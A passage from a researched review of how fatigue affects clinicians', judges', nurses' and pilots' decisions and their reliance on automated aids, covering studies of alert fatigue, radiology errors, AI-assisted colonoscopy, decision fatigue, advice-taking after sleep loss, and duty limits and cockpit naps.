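| **Noon** | 38.3% |
| **1 p.m.** | 40.2% |
| **3 p.m.** | 34.3% |
| **4 p.m.** | 32.0% |

After adjustment for patients' age, income, insurance, illnesses and other characteristics, the odds of vaccination fell by about 5% with each later hour.

In the third season, three of the practices added a software prompt for medical assistants, who check patients' vital signs before the doctor comes in. The assistant had to accept or cancel a vaccine order, and the doctor then reviewed and signed any accepted order. Over the whole season, the vaccination rate rose from 52.2% to 59.3% at these practices and fell from 47.2% to 45.6% at the eight comparison practices. Kim and colleagues estimated the prompt's effect at 9.5 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 14.3).

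Vaccination rates still fell over the day with the prompt in place. The 4 p.m. rate rose from 33% to 40%, almost matching the 8 a.m. rate before the prompt (41%), but morning rates rose too. Forgetting can't fully explain the decline, because the prompt removed the need to remember.

If assistants had dismissed many more prompts as they tired, the prompt should have helped much less in the afternoon. Kim and colleagues describe the gains as similar throughout the day, although the gain of about seven points at 4 p.m. is at the low end. They counted orders but did not report how often assistants cancelled the prompt at each hour, so the afternoon decline may reflect assistants cancelling more orders, doctors signing fewer, or patients refusing more often.

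Kim and colleagues suggest that clinics run late and rush their last patients, or that staff suffer from decision fatigue. The small recovery after noon fits both explanations, since a lunch break lets staff rest and lets a late clinic catch up. The researchers found no sign that people who usually get the vaccine tend to book morning appointments, but a patient seen at 4 p.m. may be in more of a hurry to get home.

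The three practices had also volunteered for the prompt, so their staff may have been unusually keen on vaccination. An earlier version at another practice prompted doctors as well as assistants. Vaccination rose by 6.6 points, but doctors complained of alert fatigue, and staff were unsure who should respond.

### Radiologists' errors on long shifts

Radiology has better records of hours worked. *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018) analyzed a year of work at a company whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals. Other radiologists reviewed the first readings, and a committee confirmed 4,294 serious mistakes in about 2.9 million examinations, or 0.15%. Significantly more of these mistakes occurred late in shifts than early, with a peak between 10 and 12 hours.

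Shifts with at least one serious error were also much busier, averaging 119 examinations compared with 68 for all shifts. A radiologist who reads more scans has more chances to make a mistake, even if her risk on each scan stays the same, so this difference alone doesn't show that heavy workloads make radiologists careless.

If every scan carried the same small risk of error, a shift with twice as many scans would be about twice as likely to contain an error, so busy shifts would be overrepresented among those with errors. The published average was 67.6 scans per shift, with a standard deviation of 60.2, so shifts with errors should then average about 121 scans ((67.6² + 60.2²) ÷ 67.6). They actually averaged 119. The higher volume on shifts with errors is therefore about what one would expect if busy radiologists were no more error-prone per scan than others.

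Health Imaging, a trade publication, reports that shifts with errors lasted 8.97 hours on average and those without lasted 7.98. If the risk of an error were proportional to the length of the shift, shifts with errors would average about 8.9 hours, so most of the difference could come from longer shifts allowing more time for errors.

The abstract by Hanna and colleagues instead gives 8.97 hours as the average time into the shift when errors happened, and later reviews repeat this. Health Imaging's version is more plausible, because errors could hardly happen an average of nine hours in when most shifts last about eight.

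The peak in the number of errors between 10 and 12 hours is better evidence of fatigue, because fewer shifts last that long and there should be fewer scans to get wrong. But without the error rate per scan in each hour, we can't rule out that the end of a long shift is the busiest part.

The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of 8,062 images that 10 trainee radiologists read on shifts of more than 10 hours. About 2% of the readings in the last two hours contained major discrepancies, compared with 1% earlier. AuntMinnie's *Night shifts take a toll on radiologist performance* describes a separate experiment by Hanna's group, in which radiologists read 20 bone X-rays less accurately after an overnight shift than when they were not fatigued.

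However, *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* compared readings of 1,006 X-rays and found no significant difference in errors between morning, evening and night shifts.

These studies measured radiologists' accuracy without an automated aid. If radiologists do become less accurate during a long shift, a good aid becomes more useful to them late in the shift, when they are also less able to catch its mistakes.

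### What else changes with the hour

Even an accurate error rate for each hour would not isolate the effect of fatigue, because patients, workload and staff also change during the day. A hospital at 3 a.m. deals mainly with emergencies, so night staff see sicker patients, whose scans may be harder to read. Late in a clinic session, a backlog can leave less time for each patient, so even rested staff would hurry. Patients who choose appointments after work may also differ from those who come in the morning.

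Sicker patients tend to trigger more alerts, and the New York clinicians accepted a smaller share of reminders when they received more of them. If sicker patients arrive at night, clinicians may dismiss more alerts then even if they are no more tired.

Confounds can also hide an effect of fatigue. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes an emergency department where supervisors corrected slightly fewer reports at night than by day, though the difference was not significant. But night staff read about 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 by day. The hospital also limited shifts to 12 hours and required 24 hours of rest before a night shift. The night radiologists may have made up for their fatigue by taking longer over each scan, as some theories of fatigue predict, or they may not have been very tired.

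Another complication is that staff who can choose their shifts tend to avoid nights if they cope badly with them, so the doctors on duty at 4 a.m. may be those whom fatigue affects least. Where hospitals assign nights to junior doctors instead, the night staff will be less experienced. The Hospitalist reports on a study of breast imaging in which time of day had a stronger effect on junior radiologists, so the effect of fatigue may also depend on experience.

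### Reading one mammogram after another

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by having a computer set the order in which people see cases. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial at 46 breast screening centers in England, covering 1.19 million women. Two specialists examined each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35. For half of the batches, the software showed the second reader the cases in the reverse of the first reader's order.

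The researchers expected a vigilance decrement, with readers missing more cancers as they tired towards the end of a batch. If both readers went through the batch in the same order, they would miss cancers in the same women. Reversing the order for one of them would give each woman's mammograms at least one reading by a fairly fresh reader.

The readers detected cancer at almost the same rate whether the orders were opposite (0.88% of women) or the same (0.87%). Contrary to the premise, a first reader was about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case as in the first. But the recall rate, the share of women whom a reader wanted to call back for further tests, fell from 6.4% for the first case in a batch to 4.6% for the 40th. Readers were therefore raising fewer false alarms as they went on.

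*Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, a later analysis of the same trial by Taylor Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, examined much longer stretches, in which readers assessed up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. This takes most readers more than two hours. To identify missed cancers, the researchers also counted those diagnosed within three years of a normal screening result. The share of cancers that readers detected did not change significantly, although they sped up from about 74 seconds per woman to 55. The recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. It fell whether readers worked through a batch forwards or backwards, so differences between the women can't explain the drop.

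Norwegian results are less reassuring. In *Time of day and mammographic reader performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2020) analyzed 2.9 million Norwegian readings by the hour and found that radiologists caught a gradually smaller share of cancers as the day went on but raised fewer false alarms. They also describe an earlier study of 610,104 women, in which correct detections fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases and false alarms fell by 19%.

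Both patterns fit a change in the threshold for calling something suspicious. A reader who needs stronger evidence before recalling a woman will raise fewer false alarms, but may also miss more cancers, depending on how cautious the reader was to begin with. English readers also took longer over each case than Norwegian readers, which may have protected them too.

A higher threshold could change how a radiologist responds to AI, although the mammography studies did not test this. She would be more likely to dismiss a warning that a scan is suspicious, and more likely to agree when the program labels a scan normal. Her reliance on the program would therefore change even if she were not trying to save effort.

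The trial is strong evidence that expert readers do not lose accuracy within a session, but weak evidence about the effects of long shifts or short sleep. The researchers did not record how many hours readers had worked that day or how tired they felt. Readers also chose when to stop, so they could take a break when they felt tired, which a night doctor with a full waiting room often can't do.

### AI help during a day of colonoscopies

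Studies of colonoscopy provide the closest evidence on how an AI aid's usefulness changes during the working day. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software highlights possible growths on the video as the doctor works. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

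The conference abstract *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* covers 1,700 procedures at the University of Montreal Hospital Center. It compares each doctor's first three procedures of the day with the fourth to seventh. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* compares early and late sessions within each half-day at a hospital in Wuhan, China. The table shows the detection rates.

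| | Without AI, early | Without AI, late | With AI, early | With AI, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal** | 39.4% | 40.9% | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| **Wuhan** | 13.7% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 22.1% |

In Wuhan, doctors working without AI found far fewer adenomas late in a session, while doctors using AI showed no such decline. In Montreal, doctors working without AI found adenomas at a steady rate throughout the session, but AI no longer improved detection after the third procedure.

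The Montreal abstract attributes this to alert fatigue, in which doctors stop looking closely at what the software marks after it has repeatedly highlighted harmless folds. Physical or mental tiredness is a less natural explanation, since it should also have affected the doctors who worked without AI.

The Montreal result is less certain than it looks. The direct test is whether detection changed more over the day with AI than without it. Judging by the published confidence intervals, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Detection rates also don't show whether doctors ignored the highlights. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so a doctor who inspects the bowel less thoroughly gets less help from it. The analysis adjusted for inspection time, but doctors can see different amounts of the bowel in the same time.

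The two hospitals also had very different detection rates without AI. At their best, doctors in Wuhan found adenomas in 14% of patients, compared with about 40% in Montreal, perhaps because the patients differed. Software can help more where doctors are missing more adenomas.

Two other trials are inconclusive. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, the software raised detection by 11.0 points before noon and 15.6 points after. Alert fatigue would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference may be due to chance. In *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method*, a trial with only two doctors at one center, detection rose slightly with AI in both the morning and the afternoon, but not significantly. The paper recommends that future studies measure doctors' fatigue objectively.

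### Accepting wrong advice

All the colonoscopy studies ask whether an aid helps doctors find more, not whether doctors follow it when it is wrong.

Radiologists sometimes follow wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

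*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern with brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated only 23% of those scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without the AI. The false marks did not sway very experienced readers.

Neither result is broken down by the hour of the shift or by how much the readers had slept, so we don't yet know whether clinicians accept more wrong AI advice late in a shift, either when reading images or when prescribing. The Berlin students followed a wrong diagnosis less often at night, but they could check it against a simple set of readings. A radiologist can usually check a mark only by looking more closely at the same image.

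*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found that radiologists in a German screening program spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. Much of this difference is probably sensible, because the tagged mammograms should be easier. But a tired radiologist who wanted to save time could do so most easily on the tagged mammograms, which would include any cancers the AI had wrongly tagged as normal.

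Differences in experience would complicate any study of this question. Inexperienced readers were the most easily misled in both experiments, and in many hospitals they cover the nights. If a hospital found that its staff accepted more wrong AI findings at 4 a.m. than at 4 p.m., it would need to compare the same people at both hours before blaming fatigue.

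## Do tired people accept defaults and advice more readily?

There is little good evidence that a day of making decisions leads people to accept whatever a system suggests. Parole judges in one study seemed to choose an easy default more often as they tired, but the way cases were scheduled may explain much of that result, and records from Swedish telephone nurses show at most a very small effect. Losing a night's sleep may have more effect. In one experiment, sleep-deprived people took more advice than rested people did, mainly from a mediocre adviser.

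### Why deciding might wear people out

The psychologist Roy Baumeister proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply, so someone who has been resisting temptations or making hard choices has less left for the next task. This theory is called ego depletion, and decision fatigue is the same idea applied to decisions. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) defines decision fatigue as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort. Decision fatigue doesn't depend on lost sleep, so a well-rested person could have it by mid-afternoon.

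If the theory is right, a control room operator who has judged 40 alarms will be more likely to approve the aid's next diagnosis, because approving it takes one click. But following a recommendation isn't always the easiest option, as with the reminders that doctors dismiss.

Another account treats mental effort as a cost. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, derive their predictions from rational inattention, a theory from economics in which people stop gathering information when more of it isn't worth the effort. Tiredness raises the cost of information, so tired people gather less and lean more on what they already believe. In the standard version of the theory:

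chance of choosing an option ∝ how often the person usually chooses it × e^(value of the option ÷ cost of information)

Suppose an operator usually accepts the aid's advice 90% of the time, and a correct decision is worth 1 unit more than a wrong one. If getting information takes effort equivalent to 0.25 units when she is rested, she accepts wrong advice about 14% of the time. If that effort doubles when she is tired and her habits stay the same, she accepts it about 55% of the time. A colleague who distrusts the aid and usually accepts its advice only 30% of the time rejects correct advice about 4% of the time when rested and 24% when tired. On this account, tired people rely more on their habits, so they accept more from a machine only if they already tended to trust it.

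### Judges, car buyers and doctors

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analyzed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two food breaks. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. The rate returned to about 65% after a break.

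Danziger and colleagues treat refusal as the default because it leaves the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusing also seems to take less work. Rulings in a prisoner's favor took 7.4 minutes and 90 written words on average, while rulings against took 5.2 minutes and 47 words. When the researchers analyzed the number of cases and the minutes elapsed together, only the number of cases predicted refusals. This suggests that making decisions tired the judges more than the passing of time did, but the two measures were so closely correlated (r = 0.72) that their effects are hard to separate.

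The rulings provide evidence about defaults but almost none about advice. A criminologist and a social worker sat on each board and advised the judge, but the researchers did not report whether judges followed that advice more often as a session went on. The researchers also left out about five cases a day in which the prosecution and defense had already agreed on an outcome. The judges approved all of these agreements, so tiredness could not have made them approve more.

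Accepting a preselected option on a new car is somewhat like accepting a machine's suggestion. In 2010 Levav and colleagues published field experiments in which German buyers configured a car one feature at a time, with a default for each. According to Danziger and colleagues, buyers accepted the default more often later in the sequence, particularly after choosing among many alternatives. Buyers may also have learned from the first few features that the defaults were acceptable, but that would not obviously explain why the number of alternatives mattered.

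In medicine, researchers have mostly looked at the time of day. According to *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, Linder and colleagues found in 2014 that primary care doctors became more likely to prescribe antibiotics as a shift went on. The usual explanation is that a prescription satisfies the patient and ends the visit quickly. *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Opioid Prescribing* reports that opioid prescribing rose similarly over the day, from 4.0% to 5.3% of appointments.

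Doctors order less cancer screening later in the day. Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Clinician Ordering*, examined 33 practices in the same Pennsylvania health system as the flu vaccination study. Doctors ordered breast screening for 63.7% of eligible women with 8 a.m. appointments and 48.7% of those with 11 a.m. appointments. The rate rose to 56.2% at noon, then fell to about 48% at 4 and 5 p.m. Orders for colorectal screening fell from 36.5% at 8 a.m. to 23.4% at 5 p.m. Women seen late in the day were also less likely to complete breast screening within a year, with 17.8% of those seen at 5 p.m. doing so, compared with 33.2% of those seen at 8 a.m.

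Hsiang and colleagues compared each doctor's orders at different hours, so differences between morning and afternoon doctors don't explain the decline. But its timing suggests that time pressure matters. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds of a breast screening order were roughly level from 1 to 3 p.m. and dropped sharply at 4 p.m. They were also low at 11 a.m., near the end of the morning session. A doctor who is running late would skip optional topics at these times, whereas a doctor who tires with each decision should order a little less every hour. The researchers could not separate the two explanations.

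In these studies, doctors did more of some things late in the day and less of others. Researchers attribute both changes to decision fatigue by calling whichever choice became more common the easy one. Each explanation is plausible, but if antibiotic prescriptions had fallen during the day, someone could have argued that tired doctors avoid the effort of choosing a drug. Andersson and colleagues consider this flexibility the field's main weakness, because few researchers specify in advance what would count as evidence.

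The effects also vary between people. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* covered 20 doctors, and only a minority showed significant differences over the day in how many tests they ordered or diagnoses they made. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* collected 23 articles, 13 of them on health care. One of the others covered 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, who became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb as they issued more forecasts in a day.

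### Could scheduling explain the parole results?

The parole study's conclusion depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) questioned this in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They examined the original data and 227 decisions from another 12 hearing days, and interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and others involved. They reported that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. These prisoners made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer.

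Legal representation alone cannot explain the whole pattern. Even if every session opened with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%, far less than the observed fall from 65% to almost zero. In *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) showed that the decline remained after they controlled for representation. However, according to Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, they did not report whether it became smaller.

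Glöckner identified a less obvious problem. Favorable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will tend to postpone cases that would have succeeded. He simulated a judge who never tires or makes a mistake. She hears 10,000 cases, 36% of which deserve to succeed, in random order and in sessions of up to an hour. If a case won't fit in the time left, she hears it first after the break.

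With five minutes left in the session, the judge could finish about 12% of the favorable cases and 46% of the unfavorable ones, so only about 13% of the cases she could finish would be favorable ((0.36 × 0.12) ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46)). The postponed cases then raise the success rate at the start of the next session. The simulation produced a steep decline and a recovery after each break, much like the real data, although the judge treated every case on its merits.

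Danziger and colleagues can reply that the judges did not know the details of upcoming cases. Glöckner concedes that foresight is a strong assumption, but thinks the thickness of a file or the presence of a lawyer might give a rough idea of a case's length. When he simulated a judge with no foresight, the decline appeared only if he dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues did for their main graph, and assumed a slight correlation between successive rulings. The decline was then about 15 percentage points.

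Overall, he estimates that scheduling could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points. Scheduling can't easily explain why judges were so favorable to the first prisoners of the day, since boards probably don't often postpone cases overnight. Fatigue could still have some effect, but a much smaller one than the headline figures.

The size of the original effect is a reason for doubt. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a standardized difference (d) of 1.96, more than twice the threshold for a large effect. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues in *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (Nautilus) that no psychological mechanism could produce so large an effect, so people should dismiss the finding. This is a good argument against depletion as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out depletion making a small contribution. The last few cases in long sessions also exaggerate the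 decline. Danziger and colleagues note in their supplement that the drop is about 45 points instead of 65 when they plot only the first 80% of cases.

### Large tests of depletion and decision fatigue

If repeated decisions use up self-control, the loss should appear in controlled experiments. Early laboratory studies seemed to find it, but in 2016 Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues coordinated a test in 23 laboratories with about 2,100 participants. According to Glöckner, they found an effect of d = 0.04, not significantly different from zero.

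Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs objected that the task in those laboratories was a poor way to deplete self-control. Vohs then led a larger test, published in 2021, that used two other procedures. Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, the effect was d = 0.06, again not significant. With an effect this small, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 52% of the time.

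The effect became significant (d = 0.08) when Vohs and colleagues put back the participants their rules had excluded, and it was larger among people who reported more fatigue. But these analyses were exploratory, and people who find a task tiring may differ in other ways.

A better defense is that a few minutes of laboratory work cannot imitate a working day. Andersson and colleagues therefore studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data, which covered about 231,000 calls and 174 nurses. The nurses rated on a five-point scale how urgently each caller needed to see someone in person.

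Andersson and colleagues compared nurses on two shifts during their afternoon overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked 0.6 hours and taken about four. Both groups received calls from the same pool of patients in an essentially random order, so neither the time of day nor how sick the callers were could explain a difference between the groups. The researchers also compared calls just before a break with calls just after one.

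They predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their "personal default", the rating they gave most often for that type of problem, and would rate cases as more urgent to be safe. In the shift overlap, the odds of choosing the default were 7% higher for the tired nurses, with a 95% interval from 6% lower to 20% higher. Nurses chose their default about half the time, so even 20% higher odds would raise that share by only about 4.5 percentage points. Tired nurses rated cases 0.07 points more urgent. Around breaks, tired nurses chose their default slightly less often and rated cases as slightly less urgent.

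Andersson and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favored no effect by more than 22 to 1 in all four tests. The ratios overstate the evidence because the analysis allowed for effects far larger than anyone would expect, which makes a small effect look like evidence for none. A rough recalculation for the shift overlap, with the prior scaled to the effects the study was designed to detect, gives about 2 to 1 against an effect on defaults and about 1 to 1 for urgency. The effect estimates are better evidence, and they show that any effect was small.

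In the same data, the share of calls given the highest urgency rating rose from 14.8% at about 8 a.m. to 19.3% at about 6 p.m. and 21.1% at about midnight. People who call at midnight may be sicker, and clinics are closed then, so this rise could be mistaken for an effect of decision fatigue.

Andersson and colleagues did not measure how tired the nurses felt, and a day shift with breaks may not be tiring enough to change their judgments. The researchers also accept that a weaker effect, or one limited to certain settings, could exist. They cite an unpublished study of judges that found a pattern similar to the Israeli one but weaker, and later court studies that had mixed results. Still, 6.5 hours of difficult calls is the kind of work that decision fatigue is supposed to affect.

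The nurses also used software that guided them through questions about symptoms. Andersson and colleagues had no data on how the nurses used it, so they could not test whether tired nurses followed it more closely.

### Taking advice after a sleepless night

Sleep loss impairs attention much more reliably than making decisions depletes self-control, so sleep-deprived people may still judge advice differently even though the depletion tests failed. Häusser, Leder and colleagues tested this in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (2016) with 96 students, 46 of whom had been awake for 24 hours. Each student estimated the flight distances between 30 pairs of European cities. After each guess, the computer showed an estimate from one of two advisers, and the student gave a final answer.

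The students believed that the advisers were earlier participants, ranked 52nd and 7th out of 100 for accuracy. The draw was rigged so that everyone got the same two advisers. The weaker adviser's estimates were wrong by 55% on average and the better adviser's by 16%. The students knew which adviser each estimate came from.

Häusser and colleagues measured how far each student moved towards the advice:

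weight of advice = |final answer − first guess| ÷ |advice − first guess|

A student who guesses 400 km, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km has given the advice a weight of 50%.

| | Rested | Sleep-deprived |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight given to the weaker adviser** | 22% | 34% |
| **Weight given to the better adviser** | 47% | 53% |
| **Average error of first guesses** | 45.5% | 51.7% |
| **Error removed by the weaker adviser's help** | 8.3 points | 4.7 points |
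| **Error removed by the better adviser's help** | 19.9 points | 26.9 points |

Only the first and last rows show statistically significant differences. Sleep-deprived students took more of the weaker adviser's advice and improved more with the better adviser. With the better adviser, their final answers were as accurate as those of the rested students.

Sleep loss also made the students slightly less selective. Rested students gave the better adviser 25 percentage points more weight than the weaker one, while sleep-deprived students gave it 19 points more. The computer named the source each time, so the students had not confused the two advisers.

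It is less clear that the extra advice-taking was a mistake. The sleep-deprived students' own guesses were off by about 52%, almost as much as the weaker adviser's. Averaging two independent estimates that are about equally accurate usually gives a better answer than either, so a 34% weight on the advice is not obviously too high. But the sleep-deprived students gained no more from the weaker adviser than the rested students did, and perhaps less.

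Häusser and colleagues suggest that sleep-deprived people may deliberately take more advice to cope with lower confidence in their own judgment, or may be more open to influence. They measured neither confidence nor self-control, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. They also tested the sleep-deprived group at 8 a.m. and the rested group at 10 a.m., and this minor difference could have added noise.

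In *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, a night without sleep did not reduce the total amount of information people used to choose between gambles. But when they stood to gain, sleep-deprived people relied less on information that would help them get the best outcome and more on information that would help them get an acceptable one.

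### Why did tired people trust advisers but check a machine?

The Berlin students, who had been awake for about as long, checked an automated aid more carefully at night and followed its wrong diagnosis less often. The tasks in the two studies differed in several ways, which may explain the apparent contradiction.

| | Flight distances | Space capsule |
|---|---|---|
| **Could people check the advice?** | No, they had only their own knowledge | Yes, by opening the relevant readings |
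| **What they knew about its quality** | Each adviser's rank out of 100 | Highly reliable but not perfect, with an explicit instruction to check |
| **Cost of following bad advice** | A less accurate answer, with no effect on pay | A continuing alarm and at least another minute of manual control |
| **Source** | Supposedly another person | A computer |
| **Possible responses** | Move any distance towards the advice | Accept the diagnosis or order a different repair |

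The most important difference is probably that only people in the capsule could check. A student who doubted her estimate of the distance from Dublin to Helsinki could not look it up, so she could make up for feeling tired only by relying more on the adviser. People in the capsule could open the readings instead. Tired people in both experiments may have been compensating with whatever help was available.

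In the capsule, the warning and the stakes would also have encouraged checking. In the distance task, students could see from the ranks that one adviser was mediocre, but not which estimates were wrong. A tired student could also hedge by moving slightly further toward a poor estimate, which an operator who has to choose one repair can't do.

Sleep loss could affect people's use of advice from software more or less than their use of advice from other people. Häusser and colleagues expect a stronger effect when an adviser is physically present, because ignoring someone to their face is awkward. Software usually creates no such pressure. But they also expect a stronger effect when advice is a definite recommendation rather than an estimate, and many decision aids give definite recommendations. These are only predictions, because neither experiment compared human and machine advice.

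### What this means for accepting a machine's recommendations

The evidence on decision fatigue gives little reason to expect that people reviewing a computer's recommendations will approve many more of them in the sixth hour than in the first, though a small increase is possible where approving is the easiest response.

If judges really do refuse parole more often as they tire, as the parole study suggests, a tired judge would agree more often with software when it recommends keeping a prisoner in jail and less often when it recommends release.

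After a night without sleep, the greater risk is probably advice that people can't easily check, such as a risk score from a program that doesn't show its evidence. If the result of the distance experiment also applies to machines, sleep-deprived people will give such a score more weight, especially when they know the program is mediocre. The added weight could still improve their decisions if the program is better than they are when tired. No experiment discussed here has tested this prediction with a machine's advice.

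Advocates of decision aids in courts also often argue that judges tire. Chatziathanasiou (2022) notes in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that writers on AI in law cite the "hungry judge" study to answer concerns about biased decision aids, and warns that the finding is too doubtful to be used this way.

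## What reduces the risk when tired people work with automation?

Short planned naps are the best-supported measure. Pilots who slept for less than half an hour in the cockpit had fewer lapses and fewer signs of sleepiness before landing. But most studies of fatigue measures tested how alert people were rather than how well they checked a machine. The Berlin students reacted more slowly at night but checked their aid more carefully, so a measure that improves alertness may not improve checking.

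### Duty limits

Duty limits cap how long people work and guarantee them time off to sleep. In *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL2.0)*, Roelen, Marsman and van Drongelen (2025) assessed Europe's limits for EASA. Pilots rated their own fatigue on the Karolinska scale at the top of descent, when the aircraft leaves its cruising altitude, and a rating of 7 or more counted as high fatigue. High fatigue was more likely on longer duties and, separately, on duties with more flights. The highest estimated probability, close to 70%, was for overnight duties of more than 11 hours by crews who might not have adapted to the local time zone, though the study had data on few such duties.

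Pilots who had slept longer in the previous 24 hours were consistently less fatigued. A weakness of duty limits is that regulators can require time off but can't make pilots sleep. The Batik Air captain had 35 hours off before his flight. European rules cap time awake at 18 hours for pilots called in from standby, but Roelen and colleagues suggest that this cap may not protect someone who slept badly beforehand. They doubt that tighter limits alone would solve the problem, and want airlines to manage fatigue according to the type of flight.

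That approach depends on pilots admitting when they are tired. The Straits Times' *3 in 4 pilots report dozing off or fighting sleep while flying* describes a voluntary online survey of about 7,200 European pilots in 2026, in which 76.8% reported a recent microsleep, about the same share as in 2023. Only 37.2% said they usually report themselves unfit when too tired to fly, and 24.2% said they fly anyway without reporting it. Half feared consequences from management if they declared themselves unfit, according to The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds*.

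Staffing also limits what regulators do. Hindustan Times' *Hold the line on pilot rest* (2026) reports that India has repeatedly deferred its new limits on night flying, which should now take full effect in March 2027. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed with the air traffic controllers' union to cut the minimum time off before a midnight shift from 12 hours to 10, according to Flying's *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers*. The change should make shifts easier to fill, but it leaves controllers less time to sleep before the hardest shift of the day.

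Self-ratings and surveys don't show whether pilots who stay within the limits watch an autopilot better than pilots who exceed them.

### Planned naps in the cockpit

*Crew Factors in Flight Operations IX* (Rosekind, Graeber and colleagues, 1994) reports the main experiment on cockpit naps, a NASA study. The researchers randomly assigned 12 pilots to have 40 minutes to sleep in their seats during cruise and nine to have no planned nap, though those nine sometimes fell asleep anyway. All the pilots flew Boeing 747s across the Pacific in crews of three, so two people stayed on duty while one slept. Pilots had 20 minutes to recover after each nap, and the rest periods ended an hour before descent.

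The pilots slept on 93% of these occasions. On average, they fell asleep in 5.6 minutes and slept for about 26 minutes. The table compares the two groups over four flights.

| | Planned nap (12 pilots) | No planned nap (9 pilots) |
|---|---|---|
| **PVT lapses in flight** | 81 | 124 |
| **Episodes of sleepiness in roughly the last 90 minutes** | 34 | 120 |
| **Pilots with at least one such episode** | 50% | 78% |

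Pilots had about 7 lapses each with a nap and 14 without. The researchers identified episodes of sleepiness from brain waves and eye movements that lasted more than five seconds. The episode totals may exaggerate the benefit of a nap. The reported averages are 2.90 episodes per pilot with a nap and 6.37 without, although 120 episodes among nine pilots would average more than 13. A later summary, *Naps as an Alertness Management Strategy* by Rosekind, Smith and colleagues, puts the rate without a nap at twice the rate with one, which is the safer figure.

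The pilots who napped didn't rate themselves as more alert than the others. The nap also didn't make up for the sleep they had lost over the trip, which averaged about nine hours by the ninth day. Two researchers were also on the flight deck, and their company may have helped keep both groups awake.

Hilditch, Arsintescu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the causes and consequences of controlled rest on the flight deck*, studied 120 ordinary long-haul flights with crews of two. Pilots could choose to take controlled rest, the regulators' term for a nap in the pilot's seat under set rules. They napped on 70% of the flights, mostly at night or when they had felt sleepier before takeoff. At the top of descent, at least two hours after waking, pilots who had napped reacted in roughly 239 milliseconds, compared with 250 for those who had not. The two groups did not differ in lapses or sleepiness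 ratings.

The improvement is about 5%, close to how much the Berlin students slowed down after 20 hours awake. The true benefit could be larger, because sleepier pilots were more likely to nap. But pilots may also nap only on quiet flights, which would make napping look more helpful than it is.

Roelen and colleagues compared duties that included controlled rest with matched duties that didn't. They likewise found no difference in high fatigue at the top of descent, though they did find one across the duty as a whole. They still conclude that controlled rest could help. Their fatigue ratings are weak evidence either way, because naps in the NASA experiment improved pilots' reactions without changing how alert they felt.

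None of these studies measured whether pilots who had napped noticed more autopilot errors. A nap should help most with noticing problems unprompted, since that depends heavily on staying awake and attentive.

### Who allows cockpit naps?

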